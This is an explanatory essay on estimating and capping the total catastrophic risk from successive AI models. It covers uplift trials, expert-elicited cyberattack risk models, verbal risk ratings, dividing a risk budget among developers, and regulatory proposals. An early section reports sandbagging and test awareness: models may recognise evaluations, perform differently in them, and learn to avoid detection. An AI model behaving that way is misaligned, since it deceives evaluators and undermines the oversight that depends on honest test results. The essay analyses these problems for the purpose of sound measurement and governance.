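A fixed test stops being useful when most models do very well on it. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the test shows little about how much more the successor can do. Companies could once rule out some biological risks by showing that their models did worse than experts on written tests. According to METR's post, they can no longer do this with most such tests, and models now tend to beat new tests within months. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, outscored 94% of virologists on questions about their own specialities.

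Uplift trials can saturate as well. If nearly everyone using AI completes a task, later models can't raise the success rate much further. Researchers then need harder tasks, and must test old and new models on both sets for a while to connect the results. The need to retest old models is another reason to archive them.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. OpenAI uses the term sandbagging for a model's ability and tendency to perform differently in a safety test than in real conditions. Its framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this, or else a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, though that doesn't prove it hid any abilities.

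If successive models get better at recognising tests, their measured risk could fall while the true risk rises. A frozen baseline does not correct for this, because the error is in the result for the new model. Similarly, METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Uplift trials may be somewhat harder to recognise than automated tests, since the questions come from real people over several weeks.

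### What trials can measure now

With a few hundred people, researchers can detect large differences between novices with and without AI on a specific set of tasks. They could learn more from the same number of people by concentrating on steps that about half the control group completes. Detecting a 10% relative rise in the success rate takes about 1,260 people per group when the starting rate is 55%, compared with 25,700 when it is much lower. But a step that half of novices can complete without AI may not be the one that prevents an attack, and estimating expected harm from progress on single steps requires a separate risk model.

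Several models could also share a control group, so testing four models would require five groups instead of the eight needed for four separate trials. METR's post proposes a large trial every six months, with cheaper written tests of each model in between. Researchers would use the trials to check whether the written tests still predicted what people could do. If evidence were needed all the time, a continuous trial could keep recruiting people as new models came out.

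A developer would often release a model before the next trial had tested it. The post argues that this is tolerable if the developer can strengthen the safeguards later and the risk in the meantime is low. This approach would not work for open-weight models. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests using statistical models based on earlier trials to predict the uplift from new systems. This would be faster, but the predictions would be least reliable for a model with capabilities its predecessors lacked.

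A trial also measures what people can do with a model now, although approval lets them use it for years. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often confuse current risk with later risk. To estimate the later risk, a trial could give people with long experience of AI the best available software for working with the model, then compare their results with those of ordinary novices.

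Experts are harder to study than novices. In its post, METR calls for pilot trials of whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons, but warns that researchers will struggle to recruit such teams and to define success at something nobody has done before. There may also be too few experts. Detecting a doubling from 6% requires two groups of 355 people, so a speciality with only 300 people worldwide could not fill even one group.

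## Whether total risk can be estimated well enough for a ceiling or a budget

Uplift trials cannot measure the total risk that a ceiling or a budget limits, because that risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm, how often they try and what defences they meet.

### Counting catastrophes that have not happened

The most direct way to estimate a risk is to count how often the harm occurs. If it has never occurred, the count still sets an upper limit on the risk, though a weak one. Suppose the harm has probability *p* in each of *N* independent trials. The chance of seeing no harm at all is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which for large *N* is roughly

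3 / *N*

By the statistical rule of three, with each year counted as a trial, ten years without a catastrophe show only that the yearly risk is probably below about 30% (26% by the exact formula). Showing that it is below a ceiling of 0.2% would take about 1,500 years without one.

Counting each model separately doesn't help. A hundred models in use for fifteen years would provide 1,500 model-years, but the 0.2% bound would apply to each model. A hundred independent models at that level have a combined yearly risk of about 18%. Successive models also share flaws, so they aren't independent trials. And if each model is more capable than the last, the old models' clean record is weak evidence about the new one.

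*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* mentions biological weapons as a case where the lack of recent attacks sets an upper bound on risk. But the rule of three puts that bound far above any ceiling a regulator would choose. The rule gives a useful answer only when the record is very long. Humanity has survived natural threats for 2,000 centuries, which gives a bound of 0.15% per century, close to Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000.

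Aviation has the same problem. Its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours is one in about 114,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. A manufacturer would need three times that long without a failure to prove by counting failures alone that a new design met the limit. Safety engineers therefore break a possible disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Building an estimate from the steps of an attack

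The research organisation SaferAI published a method for doing this with AI in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, the expected yearly harm is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by only 20%, the expected harm would more than double, to $20.7 million.

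Modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack, and then list the steps in each one. Murray and colleagues took their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of 14 goals that attackers pursue during an intrusion, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Modellers estimate the chance of each step assuming the previous one succeeded, then multiply the chances to get the chance that the whole attack succeeds. Sometimes an attacker can try two independent methods for a step and needs only one to work. If the methods have a 30% and a 20% chance of success, there is a 6% chance that both work, so the chance for that step is 30% + 20% − 6%, or 44%.

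After estimating a baseline without AI, the modellers link each factor to a benchmark. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking exercises, and another, BountyBench, uses 40 real software flaws. The modellers ask experts how a factor would change if attackers had an AI that could complete a particular task and all the easier ones. When a new model comes out, a developer could update the risk estimate from its benchmark results without consulting the experts again.

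Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. The modellers fit a probability distribution to these answers. For quantities such as the number of attacks, they use one whose mean is

(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

where *m* is the most likely value and *a* and *b* are the fitted limits. With a most likely value of 100 and limits of 50 and 600, the mean is 175. Simply multiplying best guesses can therefore go badly wrong. If four independent factors were all skewed like this one, the true mean of their product would be more than nine times the product of the best guesses.

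The modellers link the benchmarks, the steps and the harm in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend on which. A computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and calculates the harm. In each run it draws all the values from one expert's estimates, because someone who is pessimistic about one factor may well be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a run would lose any such correlation and make the total look more certain than it is.

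### Ransomware attacks on smaller companies

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios, in which attackers at the third of five skill levels use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so a full set of answers required 50 estimates. The experts answered twice, with a discussion in between.

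Murray and colleagues calculated the risk at two levels of AI capability. The lower level matched the best results they had in October 2025, when one model completed 55% of the Cybench tasks and another completed 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The higher level was that of a hypothetical AI that could complete the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. Models have improved so much since then that the higher level may be the better guide to current risk.

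The experts' estimates implied more risk at both levels. A small number of very bad outcomes pulled the mean above the middle half of the simulated values. If a ceiling applied to the mean, as the NRC's limits do, the decision would depend heavily on the few most extreme estimates.

Murray and colleagues tested whether experts who disagreed more with the group also gave wider ranges, as people aware of being outliers should. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some were probably too confident or not confident enough. One expert, apparently overlooking the no-AI baseline, gave a figure a third of its size. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. These checks test whether the answers are coherent, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all nine experts could still be far from the truth.

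For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human specialist checked its answers for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both human experts and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's.

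At the October 2025 level of capability, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, including espionage by the most capable attackers. Part of the fall in that scenario came from the language model's prediction that AI tools would hinder these attackers. But the model's ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the mean. If a budget relied on such estimates, an AI model could get credit for reducing risk merely because the estimator drew its ranges differently.

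Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### From nine scenarios to a total

Expected losses can be added across scenarios, but adding these nine would not give the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. The sum would overstate the risk in some respects, because the estimates assume that attackers have an AI without working safeguards and that defenders don't improve. It could also count the same criminals twice if they moved from data theft to ransomware. In another respect it would understate the risk, because it omits scenarios that nobody modelled. Ziosi and colleagues observe that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, so a developer may not know how much its total leaves out.

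The method also works poorly for new kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any uplift gives zero. The modellers would have to choose the number of future attackers with no past rate to start from. Many of the catastrophes that a ceiling is meant to prevent are of this kind.

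Expected losses also don't show how likely a catastrophe is. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately because experts find them hard to judge by intuition.

SaferAI has tested its method mainly on cyberattacks, but intends it to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control too. For biological weapons, uplift trials might provide some of the inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Luca Righetti and John Halstead that starts from a hypothetical trial result, such as a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. They then estimate how much this would raise the chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. A trial can measure the change in what undergraduates can do, but estimating the resulting change in epidemic risk still depends largely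 on judgement.

Even with a complete list of risks, the total depends on which figures are added. Suppose there are ten separate risks, each with a median estimate of 0.02% a year and a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of that. The medians add up to 0.2%, the means to 0.53% if the distributions are lognormal, and the upper ends of the ranges to 2%. The sum of the means is the right figure to compare with a ceiling or deduct from a budget, because it gives the expected total whether or not the errors are related. The true total would approach 2% only if most of the estimates were far too low at once, which could easily happen if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption.

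### CENTRY's running estimate

*CENTRY* proposes updating the risk estimate continually while an AI system is in use. A separate monitoring program observes what the system receives and does, but not its internal workings. It predicts the next interaction and measures how surprising the actual one is. It then estimates how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model, and adjusts the system if any estimate exceeds its limit.

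The worked example is an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. A clinician asks about using two drugs together, and the assistant replies, without citing a source, that no special monitoring is needed. The monitor had predicted only a 4% chance of such a confident reply, so its measure of surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.2, above its alert level of 2.5. It then rates the data at 0.977, the hardware at 0.011 and the model at 0.036, against limits of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Because the data rating is so high, the monitor restricts the assistant to approved sources and requires two of them to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. It predicts that the data rating will fall to about 0.02.

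All these figures are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested *CENTRY* experimentally on a large AI system. In the example, 0.977 is the probability that a hidden variable in the monitor's model is above zero. Like the other ratings, it is not a probability of harm, so nobody could deduct it from a 1% budget for catastrophes.

*CENTRY* does include a mathematical result that connects the ratings to the true risk. The chance that the true risk exceeds its budget is at most

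*α* + *η*

where *α* is the chance that the rating exceeds its limit, and *η* is the chance that the true risk is over budget while the rating looks acceptable. The monitor can control *α* by intervening, but *η* has to come from evidence about real cases. By the rule of three, showing that *η* is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent, audited cases without a single miss. A hospital might collect that many for advice about medicines. Nobody could do it for catastrophes.

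The baseline for measuring surprise also moves, because the monitor keeps learning what to expect. If a system's behaviour worsened slowly enough, each interaction could look normal. The risk limits are fixed, so the ratings might still reveal the change, but only if they track the true risk. Somebody would also have to combine the results for successive models from different companies.

### Ratings in words

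Developers' frameworks mostly describe risk in words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and that Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining moderate.

Nobody can add risk ratings such as "low" without knowing what range of probabilities each covers. Suppose a developer defines "very low" as a yearly risk below 0.1% and "low" as 0.1% to 1%. Ten independent models rated "low" could then have a combined yearly risk anywhere from about 1% to almost 10%. If the developer rated one model "very low" and its successor "low", the risk might have risen from 0.09% to 0.11%, or from 0.001% to 0.9%.

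Broad ratings can also hide risk that rises with each model. If the series in the ten-model example continued, the first 24 successors would all be rated "low", even though the 24th would be almost ten times as risky as the starting model.

A regulator could still set a limit in words, such as approving no model rated above "low". This would work as a ceiling if the word had a fixed, published meaning. Otherwise, the people who assign the ratings could gradually accept more risk under the same word, perhaps without noticing. With published ranges, a regulator could also keep a crude budget by counting each model's risk as the top of its range. If the top of the "very low" range were 0.1%, ten models with that rating would have a total risk of at most 1%.

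*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a similar compromise by Wisakanto and colleagues, who sort harms into probability bands that span orders of magnitude. Such bands make sense when estimates are uncertain by a factor of ten, but most steps in a gradual increase would leave the risk in the same band.

### Limits that no developer has stated

Even a perfect estimate would be little use without a limit to compare it with. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined states the developer's risk tolerance (the most risk it will accept) as a combination of probability and severity.

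Some developers specify a severity of harm. xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI refers to thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But OpenAI does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models because it considered its thresholds for those risks exploratory.

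Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, with 22%, and no developer described how it would set one. None gave a numerical standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

These scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more in practice. SaferAI conducted the study and also developed the risk modelling method, so the criteria favour developers that quantify risk. But any reader can check whether a framework specifies what probability is acceptable.

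Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer implicitly decides how much risk to accept when it decides which safeguards are sufficient. If the developer doesn't state that limit, outsiders have trouble judging the decision or noticing if the developer later accepts more risk.

### Rough numbers or none

SaferAI argues for numerical estimates mainly because people can detect when they are wrong. A developer that predicts a tenfold rise in cybercrime damage from AI has a reason to revise its model if losses stay level, whereas almost any outcome fits a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime. Experts can also use numbers to find the source of a disagreement. Two people who both call a risk "low" may discover that one expects 20 attackers and the other 2,000.

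On the other hand, a figure can seem more reliable than it is. Readers may remember "0.1%" and forget that the true value could be ten times higher. Experts who review a finished estimate may also stay too close to it, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge of their own review process. The gap between the human experts' estimates and the language model's shows how much the choice of estimator matters. A developer free to choose the estimator could make the same model pass or fail.

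These objections are good ones against publishing a single number from an estimator the developer has picked, but weaker against a published range produced by a method the developer had to choose before it built the model. Ratings in words don't solve the problem, because somebody still has to judge the risk, and outsiders can see less of the reasoning. So rough numbers seem better than none, provided nobody uses them to settle differences smaller than their margin of error.

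### The accuracy a ceiling needs

For a ceiling, an estimate only has to show whether a model's risk is above or below the limit. If the limit is 0.2% a year and the true risk is 0.001%, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten still correctly puts the model below the limit. The closer the risk is to the limit, the more accurate the estimate has to be.

The next table applies a 0.2% ceiling to the ten-model example. It assumes that the median estimates are correct and that the errors are lognormal, with a 90% chance that the true risk is within the stated factor of the estimate. One version of the rule compares the mean risk with the ceiling. The stricter version requires the developer to be 95% sure that the risk is below the ceiling.

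| Margin of error | Highest median allowed if the mean must pass | Last model to pass | Highest median allowed if the developer must be 95% sure | Last model to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200% | 7th successor | 0.200% | 7th successor |
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.194% | 6th successor | 0.133% | 3rd successor |
| Factor of 3 | 0.160% | 4th successor | 0.067% | None |
| Factor of 10 | 0.075% | None | 0.020% | None |

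With a factor of three, a ceiling on mean risk would still work, though it would stop the series three models early. With a factor of ten, even the starting model would fail, although its median risk is only half the limit. The tenfold gap between human and machine estimates for a single scenario suggests that current methods are closer to the bottom row than the top. A regulator could raise the ceiling to let more models through, but if the estimates were right, it would be accepting more risk than it intended.

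Developers could try to avoid this modelling by making a safety case, which argues directly that a system is safe. But high confidence in the conclusion requires even higher confidence in each supporting claim. If the argument needs ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that they are all true. To be 99.8% sure, it would need to be 99.98% sure of each. A false claim would not necessarily lead to a catastrophe, so the risk could be below 0.2% even if the developer were less sure of the claims, but it would need other evidence to show this.

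### The accuracy a budget needs

Every estimation error changes the total in a budget, even an error about a model far below any yearly ceiling. Suppose 30 models each carry a true risk of 0.01%. With a ceiling of 0.2% on each model, every estimate could be three times too high or too low and still be below the ceiling. The models' true total is 0.3%, but the total recorded in a budget would be 0.1% if every estimate were three times too low and 0.9% if every estimate were three times too high.

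Random errors matter less, because they partly cancel. If a single estimate is uncertain by a factor of three, its standard deviation is about 75% of its mean. The sum of ten such estimates, equal in size and with independent errors, has a standard deviation of about 24% of its mean. A budget can therefore work with fairly imprecise estimates if they are right on average, but not if the method consistently underestimates risk.

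Analysts could look for such a bias by testing the method on common harms. If it predicted 50 successful ransomware attacks a year and 200 took place, chance could not explain the difference, and they would have reason to distrust its other estimates too. The check would be rough because, as Murray and colleagues warn, victims often hide attacks, most failed attempts go unreported, and ransom payments vary greatly from year to year. A method that worked well for ransomware could still fail for biological weapons, where the attackers and the obstacles are different.

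If analysts did find a bias, they would have to recalculate the risk of every model already counted against the budget. If they applied the correction only to later models and it lowered the estimates, the remaining budget would last longer even though no model had become safer.

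## Who would keep the account and stop the limit from moving

A limit on total risk covers several developers, so someone has to collect their estimates, add them up and reject any model that would push the total over the limit. A developer, an industry body or a government could try to do this.

### What each bookkeeper can see and refuse

A developer knows its own models best because it has the weights, the test results and the usage records. It can also cancel a release whenever it likes. But it knows little about other developers' models, so its ledger can cover, at best, its own share of the limit. According to Infocom, OpenAI describes its recent pause in training as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

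Outsiders would also have to take that ledger on trust. Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next frontier model's training from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training begins. The blogger still believes something moved, because Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. A risk ledger would be more credible if false entries carried similar legal risk.

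An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could collect figures from all its members. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to agree on a joint framework for pacing development. But an industry body has only the information its members send, and it can do little more than expel a member that ignores it. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break competition law.

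Another problem with an industry body is that its members would all gain from a higher limit. They have good reason to check each other's figures, because when developers divide a fixed limit, a larger share for one leaves less for the others. The body might therefore police the shares quite well but do a poor job of keeping the limit itself from rising.

A public regulator can demand records from every developer in its territory and block a release over the developer's objections, but it would first have to build most of its expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a regulatory framework proposed by OpenAI, warns that the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the institutions to carry out assessments mostly don't exist yet.

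Embedded evaluators could help. They are outside experts who work within a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to host them, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving the evaluators the full access promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

Developers could make the estimates, evaluators could check them, and a regulator could add them up and make the decisions. Everyone would have to use the same method. If two companies are each allowed to add 0.4 percentage points of risk and one underestimates its risk threefold, that company will add 1.2 points.

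A detailed plan for this kind of account exists, but it counts computing power instead of risk. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% when development is paced. They think companies could cheat on the basic version, but that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. Risk estimates are far less accurate, so a regulator could enforce a computing limit much sooner than a risk limit, but it would still have to judge how much danger a given amount of computing creates.

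### Dividing a limit among four developers

Suppose a regulator allows frontier developers to add a total of 1.2 percentage points of risk over ten years. Developers A, B and C already have models on the market and created 60%, 30% and 10% of last year's risk. D is a newcomer and has released nothing. The four together want 1.6 points, which is 0.4 more than the limit. The table shows four ways to divide the limit.

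| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Equal shares | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| First come, first served | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shares by past risk | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Auction | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Equal shares are simple, but they give C and D 0.1 points more than each needs and leave A 0.5 points short. Equal shares also reward companies for splitting up. If A split into two companies, there would be five shares of 0.24 points, and A's owners would control 0.48.

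Under first come, first served, A and B use up the whole limit because their models are ready first. The Clean Air Act divides its pollution increments this way. For AI, the same rule would encourage developers to rush their models out before the limit was used up.

Shares based on past risk give the most to the developers who have been the most dangerous. Developers who knew the rule in advance would also have a reason to take more risk before the count. The US sulphur dioxide programme for power plants reduced this problem in its first phase by basing each plant's allowance on the fuel it had burned in 1985–87, multiplied by a standard emission rate. A dirty plant therefore got no more than a clean one that had burned the same amount. An AI regulator could similarly use past revenue or computing power, but D would still get nothing.

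The auction row is based on the assumption that A would pay the most per point, followed by D, B and C. D can now enter the market, and the regulator can spend the proceeds on defences. But a rich developer might buy shares just to keep its rivals out, so the regulator would probably have to cap how much any company can hold. The regulator could also combine methods, as the sulphur dioxide programme did by giving most allowances to existing plants and auctioning a small percentage each year.

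If developers can sell unused shares, they also have a reason to make their models safer. A developer that cuts a model's risk from 0.3 to 0.2 points can sell the difference, and the total stays the same.

Risks that come from combining models are harder to divide. If they always count against the later model, D could use up its budget on a danger that exists mainly because A released open weights years earlier. The regulator could split the risk between them, but A may already have used up its share of the budget.

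All four methods keep the total at 1.2 points. The choice between them matters a great deal to the developers, but less to the public than whether the total holds.

### Developers outside the scheme

Any scheme has to define which developers it covers. Anthropic proposed a definition in June 2026. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. This spares small companies the paperwork. But ten exempt developers that each added 0.05 points of risk would together add 0.5 points, more than B wanted in the example.

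The regulator could set aside part of the limit for developers it doesn't control, including foreign ones. If it expected them to add 0.4 points, it would have 0.8 left to distribute. If they actually added 1.2 points, they would use up the entire limit. The regulator would then have to stop every developer it did control or admit that its limit no longer covered total risk.

However, outsiders' progress depends partly on the companies inside the scheme. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them closely. Followers can train on a leading model's answers, copy methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also argues that limits on American companies would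 slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal.

If this is right, a national limit would control more of the total risk than it appears to, and a leading developer's release can also raise the risk from outsiders. The developer's entry in the account should include that increase.

Analysts disagree about how far a national limit can go without other countries. ChinaTalk's analysis concludes that the US could slow down and probably keep its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

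### One project described as several

The Clean Air Act shows how companies can get around a rule that examines one change at a time. A plant's owner needs a special permit for a change that raises nitrogen oxide emissions by 40 tons a year or more. An owner planning a 50-ton increase could describe it as two changes of 25 tons each, and neither would need the permit.

In January 2009 the EPA told owners to combine changes that are "substantially related", which roughly means that one depends on the other technically or economically. Changes don't qualify just because they both serve the plant's general purpose. The EPA presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate, although evidence can overturn this. The agency soon suspended the policy to reconsider it, and did not put it into effect until November 2018. States that run their own approved permit programmes don't have to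 adopt it.

Enforcement is difficult because the owner usually decides whether two changes are related. Under the federal rules, an owner who expects an increase of less than half the significant amount does not have to keep special records of the calculation. Ten changes of 19 tons each could therefore add 190 tons without such records. Inspectors may not discover a split project until years later. Several federal appeals courts have ruled that building without the permit is a violation only during construction, so the government may have just five years after that to seek fines.

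Even perfect enforcement would not stop a gradual increase, because the policy combines only the parts of one project. The EPA's rules also count other recent increases and decreases in a plant's emissions, generally over about five years, but only once a project is significant by itself, so a long series of small, unrelated changes never triggers that count.

A similar rule for AI would catch a developer that released a model without its hacking tools and added them a month later as a minor update. It would probably not combine the successors in the ten-model example. Each works without the next and earns its own revenue, so a developer could reasonably call them separate projects. A regulator would still have to count every model to limit their total risk.

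### Resets and waivers

A limit can also move while every developer obeys it. If a regulator adopts a new baseline and restarts the count at zero, developers get a fresh allowance on top of what they have already used. The regulator should therefore carry the old total forward whenever it changes the method.

A change to a limit is easier to notice if the limit is a number. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think OpenAI's proposed measure can be manipulated, but less easily than a requirement to write a convincing safety case. A developer can still choose favourable test text, but it can't meet the limit just by arguing more persuasively.

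Waivers are harder to deal with because they can be justified. Suppose A breaks the rules and adds 0.3 points more than its share. If B and C each get a waiver to match it, the total excess grows from 0.3 points to 0.9. OpenAI's marginal-risk clause is a conditional waiver of this kind. Under a fixed limit, A's excess should instead reduce how much risk everyone can still add.

It would be unfair to make B and C compensate for A's violation, and they might leave the scheme. Under the sulphur dioxide programme, a plant that emits more than its allowances permit must itself pay a fine for each extra ton and give up the same amount from a later year's allowances. An AI regulator could likewise deduct A's excess from A's next share. This wouldn't work if A were abroad or planned to stop releasing models, so the regulator might still grant some waivers. It could at least give each waiver an end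 date and record the extra risk as a debt.

### What present law requires

The European Commission comes closest to being able to keep such an account. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

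Signatories of the Code of Practice must judge each model against risk criteria they set themselves, but it isn't clear which baseline they may use. Williams and colleagues think the Code lets a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it from theft, but they find it less clear whether a company may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against other harms.

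The Commission receives reports from many developers, so it could try to add up their risks. Neither the Act nor the Code requires it to, and the companies' different criteria would make the sum very rough. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) grades 18 models on a common scale, using 19 public tests sorted into the Code's four categories of risk. But the grades are not probabilities of harm, and a company's grade summarises its models. A company with ten models graded B could get the same B as a company with one, even if its ten models created much more risk in total.

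California requires large frontier developers to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report that combines information about safety incidents at different companies, but nobody has to estimate the total risk of future incidents.

Illinois has added a requirement for outside audits. An auditor can check whether one company reports its figures honestly, and any shared account would need that check. But someone would still have to collect comparable figures from every company. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, finds that governments still disagree about key definitions and which developers to cover.

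The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for each company to have internal controls and an outside auditor. It is voluntary and assigns no one to add up the companies' risks. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord but warned that a single company backing out of its commitments could endanger the public.

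### Amodei's legislative proposals

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed that Congress make such commitments binding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five elements that Amodei thinks a law should contain:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
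- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** The government could block training or deployment if a model passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

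The proposals go further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, which called for the government to have the power to block or deter dangerous deployments. Amodei would extend that power to internal training and use. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules.

According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them. This would stop companies from loosening the thresholds themselves, but the agency could still do so. If it raised them each time safeguards improved, it would need a way to check that total risk wasn't rising.

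Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period. Lifland's modelling suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks, but both figures are very uncertain. He supports the first three proposals, but would rather limit the computing power used for AI research than adopt the pacing rule. He also thinks the current state of risk assessment makes arguments over which models to block unavoidable.

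Mowshowitz doubts that the risk assessments would be hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework to comply with California's law and a separate policy of its own. A regulator that received only the framework might not see the figures the company uses to make decisions.

None of the five elements, as Amodei lists them, requires anyone to add up risk across models or companies. The assessments and the power to block both apply to one model at a time.

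The proposals would still provide much of what an account needs, including regular estimates, independent checks and an agency that can refuse to approve a model. Congress could also require the agency to publish the combined risk each year and consider it before approving another model. Congress did something similar for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators had mostly supervised banks one at a time, so in 2010 Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council to watch for risks to the financial system as a whole.
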